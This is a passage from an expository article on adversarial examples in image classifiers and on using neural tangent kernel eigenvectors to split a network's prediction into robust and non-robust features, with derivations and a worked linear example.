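# Robust and non-robust features in the eigenvectors of the neural tangent kernel

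## Adversarial examples, features and the tangent kernel

In machine learning, a feature is a function that takes an input, such as an image, and returns a number that may help predict the input's label. A robust feature still predicts the label when someone slightly alters the input to spoil the prediction, and a non-robust feature does not. The neural tangent kernel (NTK) is a function of two inputs that measures how far a training step on one moves a neural network's output on the other. For very wide networks, it determines the trained network's average prediction. In *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?*, Tsilivis and Kempe (2022) used the kernel to break a network's prediction into a sum of features and then measured which of those features still predict the label under attack.

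The work bears on the open question of why accurate neural networks are so easy to mislead. One answer is that networks learn patterns that do predict the label but that a tiny change to the input can reverse. This is hard to check in an ordinary trained network because nobody can write down the patterns one by one, as one can in the kernel setting.

### Attacks and adversarial training

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly, within a fixed limit, so that a classifier that classified it correctly now gets it wrong. Let $x$ be the original input, $y$ its label and $\delta$ the change. The limit is usually a bound on the size of $\delta$, which Tsilivis and Kempe measure by the $\ell_\infty$ norm, the largest change to any single number in the input. The condition $\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon$ means that each pixel value can change by at most $\epsilon$. They use $\epsilon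 = 0.3$, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. For CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, they use $8/255$, or eight of the 255 steps between black and full brightness.

The clean accuracy of a classifier is the share of inputs it classifies correctly before an attack. Its robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under one. An attacker who knows the classifier $f$ looks for the permitted change that raises the loss $\mathcal{L}$ (the number that training tries to make small) as far as possible:

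$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \mathcal{L}(f(x+\delta), y).$$

For a neural network this problem generally has no exact solution that anyone can compute cheaply, so attacks approximate it. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes one step:

$$\tilde{x} = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(f(x), y)\right).$$

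The sign of each entry in the gradient $\nabla_x \mathcal{L}$ shows whether raising or lowering that pixel increases the loss. FGSM uses only these signs and moves every pixel by the full $\epsilon$. If the classifier's output were a linear function $w^\top x$, this would be the best possible attack and would shift the output by $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights. That sum grows with the number of pixels. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, so with weights of size 1, a change of $8/255$ to each adds up to about 96. Goodfellow and colleagues conjectured that real networks are close enough to linear for small changes to add up in the same way and cause errors. In one test, a maxout network (a network whose units each output the largest of several linear functions) misclassified 89.4% of the attacked inputs, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

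The review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) describes a targeted version of the attack alongside the original. The attacker picks a wrong label $t$ and steps against the gradient of the loss for $t$ to move the classifier's output towards that class.

FGSM is cheap, since it needs only one gradient. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, stress that its inventors built it for speed and that it does not find the smallest successful change. Several smaller steps do better. Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the sign step with a smaller step size $\alpha$ and, after each step, moves the result back inside the limit:

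$$x^{k+1} = \Pi_{\mathcal{B}_\epsilon(x)}\left[x^k + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(f(x^k), y)\right)\right].$$

Here $\mathcal{B}_\epsilon(x)$ is the set of inputs within $\epsilon$ of the original $x$, and the projection $\Pi$ clips each pixel to that range. *Kernels, Data & Physics* (Cagnetta, Oliveira and colleagues, 2023), lecture notes whose authors include Tsilivis and Kempe, gives 40 steps of $2/255$ as a typical setting for CIFAR-10 and reports that it breaks ordinary trained models completely. Robust accuracy therefore depends on the attack used to measure it. A stronger attack can only lower it, so a figure based on FGSM alone may overstate the classifier's robustness.

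The standard defence is adversarial training, in which the network trains on inputs that are attacked afresh at each step. Formally it replaces the usual loss by its worst case within the limit:

$$\min_w \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in \mathcal{B}_\epsilon} \mathcal{L}(f(x+\delta; w), y)\right].$$

In practice, one runs PGD against the current weights $w$, takes an ordinary gradient step on the attacked images, and repeats. The worst $\delta$ changes with the weights, so it is not obvious that this lowers the worst-case loss. Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, justify it with Danskin's theorem, which shows that for continuously differentiable functions, the gradient at the worst $\delta$ gives a direction in which the worst-case loss falls. PGD finds only an approximately worst $\delta$, so the theorem does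 not strictly cover the practice, but the loss fell consistently in their experiments.

### Brittle features that predict the label

Adversarial training works even without an explanation of why adversarial examples exist. Linearity is at best part of the reason. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, point out that some adversarial examples violate the local linearity of the classifier, and that less linear classifiers are not more robust. They attribute adversarial examples to the data instead. Training leads a classifier to use any pattern that predicts the label, and some of these patterns are real and generalize to new data but are so faint that a small change to the input can reverse them.

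A toy problem that Cagnetta and colleagues take from Tsipras and colleagues (2018) illustrates the idea. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. One coordinate of the input, $x_0$, equals the label 90% of the time. Each of $d$ further coordinates equals $10y/\sqrt{d}$ plus random noise of standard deviation 1. With $d = 10{,}000$, each of these has mean $0.1y$, and its sign alone matches the label only about 54% of the time. Averaging them shrinks the noise to 0.01 and leaves the mean at $0.1y$, so the sign of the average is almost never wrong. But an adversary who can change every coordinate by up to 0.2 can shift that mean to $-0.1y$, which makes the average almost always wrong. The same change cannot flip the sign of $x_0$, which is always $+1$ or $-1$, so $x_0$ stays 90% accurate. A classifier built for accuracy relies on the average, so making it robust means relying on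 $x_0$ instead and losing nearly ten percentage points of clean accuracy.

Ilyas and colleagues turn this into definitions. They take two classes with labels $\pm 1$, and a feature is any function $f$ from inputs to real numbers, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. A feature is $\rho$-useful, for some $\rho > 0$, if it correlates with the label:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[y \cdot f(x)\right] \ge \rho.$$

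A useful feature is $\gamma$-robust, for some $\gamma > 0$, if the correlation stays positive when an adversary picks the worst permitted change to each input:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y \cdot f(x+\delta)\right] \ge \gamma.$$

A useful non-robust feature passes the first test with $\rho$ clearly above zero but fails the second for every $\gamma \ge 0$. Ordinary training lowers a loss that depends only on the quantity in the first test, so it does not favour robust features over non-robust ones.

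They also solve a case exactly. Suppose the inputs of the two classes follow Gaussian distributions with means $\mu$ and $-\mu$ and the same covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how much the inputs vary in each direction. The best classifier is then $\mathrm{sign}(x^\top \Sigma^{-1} \mu)$. The inverse $\Sigma^{-1}$ divides by the variance, so a direction in which the data hardly vary can get a large weight, and a small step along it moves the output a long way. For a given total variance, the classifier is least vulnerable when the variance is equal in all directions. Training against an adversary leaves the estimated means alone and pads the estimated covariance towards a multiple of the identity matrix, which cuts the weight on the low-variance directions even though they help on clean inputs. (The proof for this last part uses a slight relaxation of the problem, which becomes exact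 as the dimension grows.)

Two experiments provide the evidence that photographs behave in this way. Both measure the size of a change by its Euclidean length, the $\ell_2$ norm, with limits of 0.25 and 0.5 on CIFAR-10. These limits are not comparable with the $\ell_\infty$ limit of Tsilivis and Kempe, because a change of $8/255$ to every number in a CIFAR-10 image has a Euclidean length of about 1.74.

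In the first experiment, Ilyas and colleagues tried to remove the non-robust features from the training images. They used the outputs of an adversarially trained network's penultimate layer, from which the last layer computes the class. For each training image $x$, they started from a different, randomly chosen image and adjusted its pixels by gradient descent until these outputs were nearly the same as for $x$. They gave the resulting image the label of $x$. Any features the robust network does not use should then come from the random starting image and be unrelated to the label. They trained a new network on these "robustified" images without adversarial attacks and tested it on the original test set.

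| Training images | Training method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, limit 0.25 | Robust accuracy, limit 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | Ordinary | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Original | Adversarial | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Robustified, starting from other images | Ordinary | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Robustified, starting from noise | Ordinary | 84.10% | 48.27% | 29.40% |
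| Control, made with an ordinary network | Ordinary | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

As a control, the same procedure was run with an ordinary network in place of the robust one. Training on the resulting images gave good clean accuracy but no robustness, so adjusting the pixels does not by itself produce robustness. The result also held when the new network had a different architecture from the one that made the images, which is evidence against the images merely encoding the old network's weights. The success is still partial. At the smaller limit, the new network keeps 48% accuracy, compared with 82% for adversarial training, and making the images requires training a robust network first.

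The second experiment leaves only non-robust features to learn from. Ilyas and colleagues trained an ordinary network, then attacked each training image with targeted PGD (100 steps, limit 0.5) until the network assigned it to a target class $t$, and labelled the altered image $t$. To a person, the new training set looks mislabelled, with a picture of a dog labelled "frog", for example. They trained a new network on this set and tested that network on clean, correctly labelled images.

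With randomly drawn targets, the new network scored 63.3% on the CIFAR-10 test set, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for training on the original images. When the target was always the next class in the list, it scored 43.7%. On a version of the larger ImageNet collection with nine broad classes, it scored 87.9% with random targets and 64.4% with fixed ones.

The score for fixed targets is lower but more informative. With random targets, a little information about the target may leak into the robust features, and Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that a network can get a small amount of accuracy from it. With fixed targets, the visible content of the pictures is consistently paired with a wrong label. A network that learned this pairing would call every dog in the clean test set a frog and score close to zero. The result was close to this when they used an adversarially trained network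 to make the images, with 5.8% of the test answers correct and 65.5% matching the shifted labels. With images from an ordinary network, 43.7% were correct and 16.2% matched the shifted labels, so the perturbations must have carried information about the target class that also holds for unseen images.

The account also offers a reason why adversarial examples transfer, meaning that an example made against one network often misleads another. Networks that learn from similar data may learn the same brittle features. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the fixed-target images made with a ResNet-50. The better an architecture then did on the clean test set, the more often adversarial examples made against the ResNet-50 misled normally trained networks of that architecture.

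These results do not show that every adversarial example exploits a useful feature, and Ilyas and colleagues cite Nakkiran (2019), who constructed some that do not. The two experiments also do not exhibit any individual non-robust feature, since the features remain implicit in the weights of the network used to make the images.

### Usefulness as accuracy

Tsilivis and Kempe keep the idea and change the yardstick. They treat each feature $\phi$ as a small classifier in its own right and ask how often it is correct. For two classes, its usefulness is its clean accuracy,

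$$\rho = \mathbb{E}\left[\mathbb{1}\{\mathrm{sign}\,\phi(x) = y\}\right],$$

where $\mathbb{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise. Its robustness is its accuracy when an adversary chooses the worst change to each input,

$$\gamma = \mathbb{E}\left[\inf_{\delta \in \mathcal{B}} \mathbb{1}\{\mathrm{sign}\,\phi(x+\delta) = y\}\right].$$

They call a feature useful if $\rho$ exceeds the accuracy of always guessing the most common class, which is 0.5 for two classes of equal size. A useful feature is non-robust if $\gamma$ is zero or very close to it. With more than two classes, the feature returns one number per class and predicts the class with the largest number. This easy extension is one reason for the change, since correlation with a label of $\pm 1$ makes sense only for two classes.

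Tsilivis and Kempe use a much weaker definition of "robust" than Ilyas and colleagues. They count a feature as robust if its robust accuracy is clearly above zero, reasoning that the adversary has then failed to destroy the feature entirely. Consider a feature that outputs only $+1$ or $-1$, with two classes of equal size. Its correlation with the label is $2a - 1$, where $a$ is its accuracy, so it is robust in the sense of Ilyas and colleagues only if its accuracy stays above 50% under attack. If it is right 80% of the time on clean inputs and 20% under attack, its correlation falls from $0.6$ to $-0.6$. Ilyas and colleagues' definition makes this a useful non-robust feature, while Tsilivis and Kempe's makes it robust even though its accuracy under attack is below chance.

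The definitions can also give different results for features that output a range of values, because correlation depends on the size of the output and accuracy does not. A feature that is right by a small margin nine times in ten, and wrong by a large margin the tenth time, can have high accuracy and a negative correlation. So when Tsilivis and Kempe describe a feature as robust, the value of $\gamma$ is more informative than the label.

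### The tangent kernel

Neither definition specifies which functions to test. Most research looks at the activations of a network's penultimate layer. Tsilivis and Kempe instead take their features from the tangent kernel, which can be derived from a short calculation of the effect of one training step.

Let $f(x; w)$ be a network with one output and weights $w$, and let $(x_1, y_1), \dots, (x_n, y_n)$ be the training data. A training step moves the weights from $w_t$ to $w_{t+1}$. If the step is small, the output on any input $x$ changes by approximately

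$$f(x; w_{t+1}) - f(x; w_t) \approx \nabla_w f(x; w_t)^\top (w_{t+1} - w_t).$$

The gradient is now with respect to the weights. An attack holds the weights still and varies the input, and training does the reverse. For the squared loss $\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i (f(x_i; w) - y_i)^2$ and learning rate $\eta$, gradient descent takes the step

$$w_{t+1} - w_t = -\eta \sum_{i=1}^n \left(f(x_i; w_t) - y_i\right) \nabla_w f(x_i; w_t).$$

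Putting the second expression into the first gives

$$f(x; w_{t+1}) - f(x; w_t) \approx -\eta \sum_{i=1}^n \Theta_t(x, x_i) \left(f(x_i; w_t) - y_i\right),$$

$$\text{with} \quad \Theta_t(x, x') = \nabla_w f(x; w_t)^\top \nabla_w f(x'; w_t).$$

The tangent kernel $\Theta_t$ is the inner product of the network's weight gradients at two inputs, and it serves as a measure of their similarity. If the output on training image $x_i$ is too low, the step raises it and also raises the output on $x$ in proportion to $\Theta_t(x, x_i)$. If the two gradients are perpendicular, correcting the error on $x_i$ doesn't change the output on $x$.

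For simple architectures one can write the kernel down. Tsilivis and Kempe use, among others, a very wide two-layer network with rectified linear units (units that output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise) and a frozen last layer. Its kernel is

$$\Theta(x, x') = \left(\frac{1}{2} - \frac{\theta}{2\pi}\right) x^\top x',$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between $x$ and $x'$. Only the lengths of the two inputs and the angle between them enter.

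This last formula contains no weights because the network is wide. In general $\Theta_t$ depends on the current weights and changes as they do. Cagnetta and colleagues, who credit Jacot, Hongler and Gabriel (2018) with the discovery, explain why this dependence fades as the width grows. In a network with one hidden layer of $m$ units, the kernel is an average over the units, so for large $m$ the random starting weights average out and the kernel begins very near a fixed function. The kernel also changes little during training, because with many units each weight needs to move only slightly for the network to fit the data. The total movement of the weights and the change in the kernel on the training data both have bounds that shrink like $1/\sqrt{m}$. The result requires a suitable random initialisation, a small learning rate and distinct training inputs, among other technical conditions.

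A network trains in the lazy regime if its tangent kernel hardly changes during training. Most networks used in practice train outside this regime. One can still compute their kernel at any moment, and this empirical tangent kernel tends to change quickly early in training and later mainly in scale. The analysis below holds exactly only for a constant kernel, written from here on as $\Theta$, without a subscript.

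Collect the kernel values for all pairs of training inputs in a table with $n$ rows and $n$ columns. This is the Gram matrix, $\Theta(X, X)$, where $X$ stands for the whole set of training inputs and $Y$ for the list of their labels. If the steps are very small and the network starts with output zero everywhere, its outputs on the training data obey

$$\frac{d}{dt} f_t(X) = -\eta\, \Theta(X, X) \left(f_t(X) - Y\right).$$

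The equation is linear, so it has an exact solution, and the solution extends to any input $x$:

$$f_t(x) = \Theta(x, X)^\top\, \Theta(X, X)^{-1} \left(I - e^{-\eta\, \Theta(X, X)\, t}\right) Y.$$

Here $\Theta(x, X)$ lists the kernel values between $x$ and each training input, $I$ is the identity matrix and $t$ is the training time. A real network starts from a random function rather than from zero, so Tsilivis and Kempe often subtract its initial output before comparing it with the formula.

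The exponential of a matrix is easiest to understand through eigenvectors. An eigenvector of the Gram matrix is a list of $n$ numbers, one for each training input, that the matrix only rescales, by a factor called the eigenvalue. The Gram matrix has $n$ mutually perpendicular eigenvectors $v_1, \dots, v_n$ with non-negative eigenvalues $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_n$. Any list of labels is a weighted sum of these eigenvectors, so each one can be treated as a pattern of labels over the training set. After training for time $t$, the error along $v_i$ has shrunk by the factor $e^{-\eta \lambda_i t}$, so the network fits the patterns with large eigenvalues first.

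For example, suppose two training inputs each have kernel value 1 with themselves and 0.8 with each other, which makes them very similar under the kernel. The eigenvectors of the kernel matrix are $(1, 1)$, with eigenvalue 1.8, and $(1, -1)$, with eigenvalue 0.2. If both inputs have the label $+1$, only 17% of the error is left at $\eta t = 1$. If one label is $+1$ and the other is $-1$, 82% is left, so training fits different labels on similar inputs much more slowly than it fits matching labels.

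With enough time the network fits even the slow patterns, provided that no eigenvalue is zero. The exponential vanishes and the prediction becomes

$$f_\infty(x) = \Theta(x, X)^\top\, \Theta(X, X)^{-1}\, Y.$$

This is kernel regression, a method much older than the tangent kernel. Its prediction is a weighted sum of the input's similarities to the training inputs, and the sign of the sum gives the class. On the training inputs, the predictions match the labels exactly. The formula depends on the training data and, through $\Theta$, on the architecture, but not on any trained weights. Writing the inverse matrix in terms of its eigenvectors splits the prediction into $n$ separate functions of $x$, which are the features that Tsilivis and Kempe test.

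## How the kernel's eigenvectors split a prediction into features

Scale each eigenvector $v_i$ of the Gram matrix to length 1. Because the eigenvectors are mutually perpendicular, the matrix is a sum of $n$ simple pieces, one for each eigenvector:

$$\Theta(X, X) = \sum_{i=1}^n \lambda_i\, v_i v_i^\top.$$

The piece $v_i v_i^\top$ is a table with $n$ rows and $n$ columns. Multiplying a list of $n$ numbers by it keeps the part of the list that lies along $v_i$ and discards everything else. To invert the whole matrix, one keeps the pieces and replaces each eigenvalue by its reciprocal:

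$$\Theta(X, X)^{-1} = \sum_{i=1}^n \frac{1}{\lambda_i}\, v_i v_i^\top.$$

Multiplying the two sums confirms this. The product of two different pieces is zero, because $v_i^\top v_k = 0$, so only the terms $v_i v_i^\top$ survive, and together they make the identity matrix. Putting the inverse into the formula for the fully trained network gives

$$f_\infty(x) = \Theta(x, X)^\top \left(\sum_{i=1}^n \frac{1}{\lambda_i}\, v_i v_i^\top\right) Y = \sum_{i=1}^n f_i(x), \quad \text{with} \quad f_i(x) = \frac{1}{\lambda_i}\, \Theta(x, X)^\top v_i\, v_i^\top Y.$$

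Each function $f_i$ is a kernel feature, the part of the kernel prediction that comes from one eigenvector. At every input, the $n$ features add up exactly to the full prediction. Tsilivis and Kempe's two-class CIFAR-10 task, cars against aeroplanes, has 10,000 training images and therefore 10,000 kernel features.

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. The product $v_i^\top Y$ is a single number, the label weight, which measures how closely the training labels follow the pattern $v_i$. The product $\Theta(x, X)^\top v_i$ adds up the similarities between the new input and the training inputs, each multiplied by the matching entry of $v_i$. Dividing by $\lambda_i$ then sets the scale. On the training inputs themselves, since $\Theta(X, X)\, v_i = \lambda_i v_i$, the eigenvalue cancels:

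$$f_i(X) = \frac{1}{\lambda_i}\, \Theta(X, X)\, v_i\, v_i^\top Y = (v_i^\top Y)\, v_i.$$

So on the training set, each feature reproduces exactly the part of the labels that lies along its eigenvector.

The same features describe the network before training has finished. The exponential in the formula for $f_t$ has the same eigenvectors as the Gram matrix, which gives

$$f_t(x) = \sum_{i=1}^n \left(1 - e^{-\eta \lambda_i t}\right) f_i(x).$$

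The functions $f_i$ stay fixed throughout, and only their multipliers change, each rising from 0 to 1 at a speed set by its eigenvalue. Cagnetta and colleagues write the squared error on the training data in the same terms:

$$\sum_{j=1}^n \left(f_t(x_j) - y_j\right)^2 = \sum_{i=1}^n e^{-2 \eta \lambda_i t}\, (v_i^\top Y)^2.$$

At the start, $(v_i^\top Y)^2$ is the amount of error that feature $i$ will eventually remove. With labels of $\pm 1$, these amounts sum to $n$.

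The split is unique only if all the eigenvalues differ. When two are equal, any two perpendicular directions in the plane of their eigenvectors work equally well, and only the sum of the two features is well defined. When two are close, a small change to the training set can mix their eigenvectors. A single feature is therefore safer to interpret when its eigenvalue is far from the others, which is more likely among the largest eigenvalues than among many tiny ones.

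### Eigenvector, extension and kernel feature

An eigenvector of the kernel matrix is a list of $n$ numbers, one for each training image. It has no value at any input outside the training set, and relabelling the images would not change it. It therefore differs from a feature, although people often use the two terms interchangeably.

Lin (2025), in *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK*, compared the kernel's eigenvectors directly with patterns that a network is known to use. One network adds two whole numbers and returns the remainder after division by 29. Earlier work had established that it does so with sines and cosines of its inputs. The top 56 eigenvectors of its empirical tangent kernel spanned almost the same space as the sines and cosines of the two separate inputs. On a scale where 28 means perfect overlap with one family of these waves, Lin measured 27.54, compared with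 1.83 for random vectors. She compared whole groups of eigenvectors because individual eigenvectors are ambiguous when their eigenvalues are close. However, her networks train outside the lazy regime, so features built from these eigenvectors are not guaranteed to add up to the network's prediction.

To test a pattern on new images, or to attack it, one needs a function of the input. The natural choice is the extension

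$$\phi_i(x) = \frac{1}{\lambda_i}\, \Theta(x, X)^\top v_i.$$

At the training inputs, $\phi_i$ equals the entries of $v_i$, and elsewhere it interpolates using the kernel's measure of similarity. Lin gives the same formula without the division by $\lambda_i$, which changes only the scale. The formula still doesn't use the labels. The sign of the function is arbitrary because if $v_i$ is an eigenvector, so is $-v_i$, and the kernel doesn't determine which of the two should go with "car" and which with "aeroplane".

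The label weight settles this. The kernel feature is the extension multiplied by the label weight,

$$f_i(x) = (v_i^\top Y)\, \phi_i(x),$$

and replacing $v_i$ by $-v_i$ now flips both factors and leaves the product alone. The multiplication can also remove a pattern completely. In the earlier example of two similar inputs that both have the label $+1$, the eigenvector along $(1, -1)$ has label weight $1 - 1 = 0$, up to scale. Its extension is a perfectly good function, but its kernel feature is zero everywhere.

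A further relative appears in theoretical work. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, replace the finite training set by a probability distribution $\rho$ over inputs. An eigenfunction $\phi$ of the kernel then satisfies

$$\lambda\, \phi(x) = \int \Theta(x, s)\, \phi(s)\, d\rho(s).$$

Approximating the integral by an average over the $n$ training inputs gives the formula for the extension, with eigenvalue $\lambda_i / n$. The extension therefore estimates an eigenfunction from a finite sample. Lim and colleagues call the eigenfunction itself a feature, although they also restate Tsilivis and Kempe's label-weighted version. A result about one kind of feature may not hold for the other, because an eigenfunction can have a very large eigenvalue and still be unrelated to the labels.

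### What a single feature's accuracy leaves out

Because Tsilivis and Kempe score each kernel feature by its accuracy, only its sign counts when there are two classes:

$$\mathrm{sign}\, f_i(x) = \mathrm{sign}(v_i^\top Y) \cdot \mathrm{sign}\, \phi_i(x).$$

Multiplying a feature by a positive constant changes neither its clean accuracy nor its robust accuracy, so the size of the label weight and the positive factor $1/\lambda_i$ inside $\phi_i$ have no effect on either. The labels only determine which side of the pattern belongs to which class, which is a single bit of information.

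A feature's contribution to the sum depends heavily on the size of its label weight. Suppose that, out of 10,000 features, one has a label weight of 50 and another a label weight of 5. If both are right on 60% of the test images, they get the same usefulness score. But on the training set, the first accounts for 2,500 of the 10,000 units of squared error that training removes, and the second for 25. A plot of usefulness against robustness leaves out label weight, so it doesn't show how much of the network's prediction comes from each feature.

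The definition of Ilyas and colleagues, which uses correlation, keeps more of this information. Scale a feature so that the average of its square over the training set is 1. Its correlation with the training labels is then

$$c_i = \frac{|v_i^\top Y|}{\sqrt{n}}, \quad \text{and} \quad \sum_{i=1}^n c_i^2 = 1.$$

This omits shifting each feature to mean zero, which does not change the average of $y \cdot f_i$ when the classes are of equal size. No kernel feature has a negative correlation with the training labels, and the squared correlations add up to at most 1. At most four features can therefore reach a correlation of 0.5, and at most 100 can reach 0.1, however large the training set. There is no such limit on accuracy, and the limit on correlations does not hold exactly for new images, because the features are no longer perpendicular there.

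With more than two classes, the labels form a table $Y$ with one column per class, so $v_i^\top Y$ is a row of label weights, one for each class. For a very wide network, all classes share the same kernel, and the feature returns this row multiplied by the single number $\phi_i(x)$. The feature therefore predicts the class with the largest label weight where $\phi_i(x)$ is positive and the class with the smallest where it is negative, so it can only predict two of the classes. On ten equally common classes, its accuracy cannot exceed 20%, so a feature that is right 18% of the time is close to the maximum, even though a full network would be much more accurate.

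### Splitting the loss gradient

The loss gradient that FGSM uses splits along the same lines as the prediction. The kernel formula comes from training with the squared loss, but a classifier's mistakes are more naturally measured by the cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct class. Tsilivis and Kempe turn the output $f(x)$ into a probability with the sigmoid function $\sigma(u) = 1/(1 + e^{-u})$. For labels of $\pm 1$, the loss can then be written as

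$$\mathcal{L}(f(x), y) = -\log \sigma\left(y f(x)\right).$$

The derivative of $-\log \sigma(u)$ is $-\sigma(-u)$, so the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(f(x), y) = -y\, \sigma\left(-y f(x)\right) \nabla_x f(x).$$

This holds for any function $f$, including the full prediction and each kernel feature taken alone. For the full prediction, the gradient on the right is a sum, $\nabla_x f_\infty = \sum_i \nabla_x f_i$. Solving the formula for a single feature gives $\nabla_x f_i$ in terms of that feature's own loss gradient, and substituting the result into the sum yields the split that Tsilivis and Kempe prove:

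$$\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(f_\infty(x), y) = \sum_{i=1}^n \alpha_i\, \nabla_x \mathcal{L}(f_i(x), y), \quad \text{with} \quad \alpha_i = \frac{\sigma\left(-y f_\infty(x)\right)}{\sigma\left(-y f_i(x)\right)}.$$

The coefficient $\alpha_i$ depends on the input and its label. Since the sigmoid lies strictly between 0 and 1, the denominator of $\alpha_i$ is never zero and $\alpha_i$ is positive, so the sum never reverses the direction of a feature's loss gradient. The coefficient corrects for a difference in confidence. A feature that is wrong by itself has a large loss gradient, and a smaller $\alpha_i$ scales that gradient down to what the feature contributes to the full model.

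For a one-step attack the coefficients are not needed at all. The factor $\sigma(-y f_\infty(x))$ is a positive number common to every pixel, so taking signs removes it, and FGSM against the full kernel prediction becomes

$$\tilde{x} = x - y\, \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\sum_{i=1}^n \nabla_x f_i(x)\right).$$

Tsilivis and Kempe present the split as a decomposition of the adversarial perturbation, with each part attributed to a different feature. The decomposition is exact for the gradient but not for the FGSM perturbation, because FGSM uses the gradient's sign, and the sign of a sum is not the sum of the signs. At a given pixel, one feature with a large gradient can outweigh hundreds with small ones and determine the direction of the change. For the same reason, the worst perturbation for a single feature is generally not the worst one for the whole model. A feature's robust accuracy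 measures its performance under an attack on that feature alone.

The coefficients are also guaranteed to be positive only with two classes. With more classes, each loss gradient involves a set of class probabilities, and the full model's probabilities can differ enough from the feature's to make the coefficient negative.

### Drawing a feature

A kernel feature is a function, so it has no single appearance. Its gradient at a particular image, though, has one entry for each number in that image and can itself be displayed as an image:

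$$\nabla_x f_i(x) = \frac{v_i^\top Y}{\lambda_i} \sum_{j=1}^n v_{ij}\, \nabla_x \Theta(x, x_j),$$

where $v_{ij}$ is the entry of $v_i$ for training input $x_j$. A bright spot marks a pixel where a small increase would raise the feature's output, and a dark spot one where it would lower it. Tsilivis and Kempe draw features in this way. Each picture belongs to a feature and an image together, and the same feature can look different at another image. It shows where the feature is sensitive to small changes, which need not be the same as the pattern it responds to. The method also requires derivatives of the kernel, which are costly to compute, and Tsilivis and Kempe give this as the reason for drawing only the features of fairly simple models.

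Lim and colleagues instead plot the size of the loss gradient $\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(f_i(x), y)$. At any one image, this gradient is the feature's gradient times a single number, so the bright regions are in the same places, but the picture no longer shows whether a pixel raises or lowers the output. They can check the method because their data contain patterns whose location is known in advance. In one dataset, the task is to separate the digits 0–4 from 5–9, and a 3-by-3-pixel patch appears in the corner of 95% of the training images of low digits but only 5% of those of high digits. For a two-layer convolutional network, the pictures of the features with large eigenvalues were bright at the patch. On photographs of water birds and land birds, where the background matches the type of bird in 95% of the training images, they were bright in the background.

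The planted pattern was visible in the pictures, at least in these examples. They also show that a prominent kernel feature may not be sensible. Lim and colleagues study shortcut learning, in which a network relies on a pattern that correlates with the label in the training data but not elsewhere. Robustness to small pixel changes does not prevent this, because a water background can stay recognizable under any permitted perturbation and still be a poor guide to the species.

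### A linear model with four points

Everything above can be worked out by hand for a linear model. Tsilivis and Kempe credit Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, with showing how such features arise in a simple linear setting. If $f(x; w) = w^\top x$, the gradient with respect to the weights is the input itself, so the tangent kernel is $\Theta(x, x') = x^\top x'$, and it never changes during training. Let the training inputs be the rows of $X$, and define $u_i = X^\top v_i / \sqrt{\lambda_i}$, which has length 1. The kernel feature then simplifies to

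$$f_i(x) = \frac{v_i^\top Y}{\sqrt{\lambda_i}}\; u_i^\top x.$$

The vectors $u_i$ are the principal directions of the data, measured from the origin. The inputs are largest overall along $u_1$, and each later $u_i$ is the direction in which they are largest among those orthogonal to the earlier ones. Each kernel feature is the input's component along one of these directions, multiplied by a fixed weight.

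The following example is a constructed illustration, not a published result. Take four inputs with four coordinates each, and treat them as the entire population, so that they serve as both training and test data:

| Input | Coordinate 1 | Coordinate 2 | Coordinate 3 | Coordinate 4 | Label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $x_1$ | 2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.05 | +1 |
| $x_2$ | 2 | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.05 | +1 |
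| $x_3$ | −2 | 0.5 | −0.1 | −0.05 | −1 |
| $x_4$ | 2 | −0.5 | −0.1 | −0.05 | −1 |

Multiplying each input by its label makes the structure clearer. With $s_1 = 2$, $s_2 = 0.5$, $s_3 = 0.1$ and $s_4 = 0.05$, the four products are $(s_1, s_2, s_3, -s_4)$, $(s_1, s_2, -s_3, s_4)$, $(s_1, -s_2, s_3, s_4)$ and $(-s_1, s_2, s_3, s_4)$. Each input therefore has three coordinates whose signs match its label and one whose sign does not, and the mismatched coordinate is different for each input.

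The signs in each column of the table give an eigenvector of the Gram matrix. The column for coordinate 1 has signs $+, +, -, +$, so the first eigenvector is $v_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}(1, 1, -1, 1)$. The other three eigenvectors follow in the same way, and all four are mutually perpendicular. The eigenvalues are $4 s_i^2$, or 16, 1, 0.04 and 0.01. The first label weight is $v_1^\top Y = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 + 1 + 1 - 1) = 1$, and the other three are also 1. The squares of the weights sum to 4, the number of training inputs, as they should.

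To build the first feature, add up the inputs with the entries of $v_1$ as multipliers. This gives $\tfrac{1}{2}(x_1 + x_2 - x_3 + x_4) = (4, 0, 0, 0)$, since all the other coordinates cancel. Dividing by the eigenvalue 16 leaves a weight of 0.25 on coordinate 1 and nothing on the rest. The same steps give weights of 1, 5 and 10 for the others, so the full model is

$$f_\infty(x) = 0.25\, x^{(1)} + x^{(2)} + 5\, x^{(3)} + 10\, x^{(4)},$$

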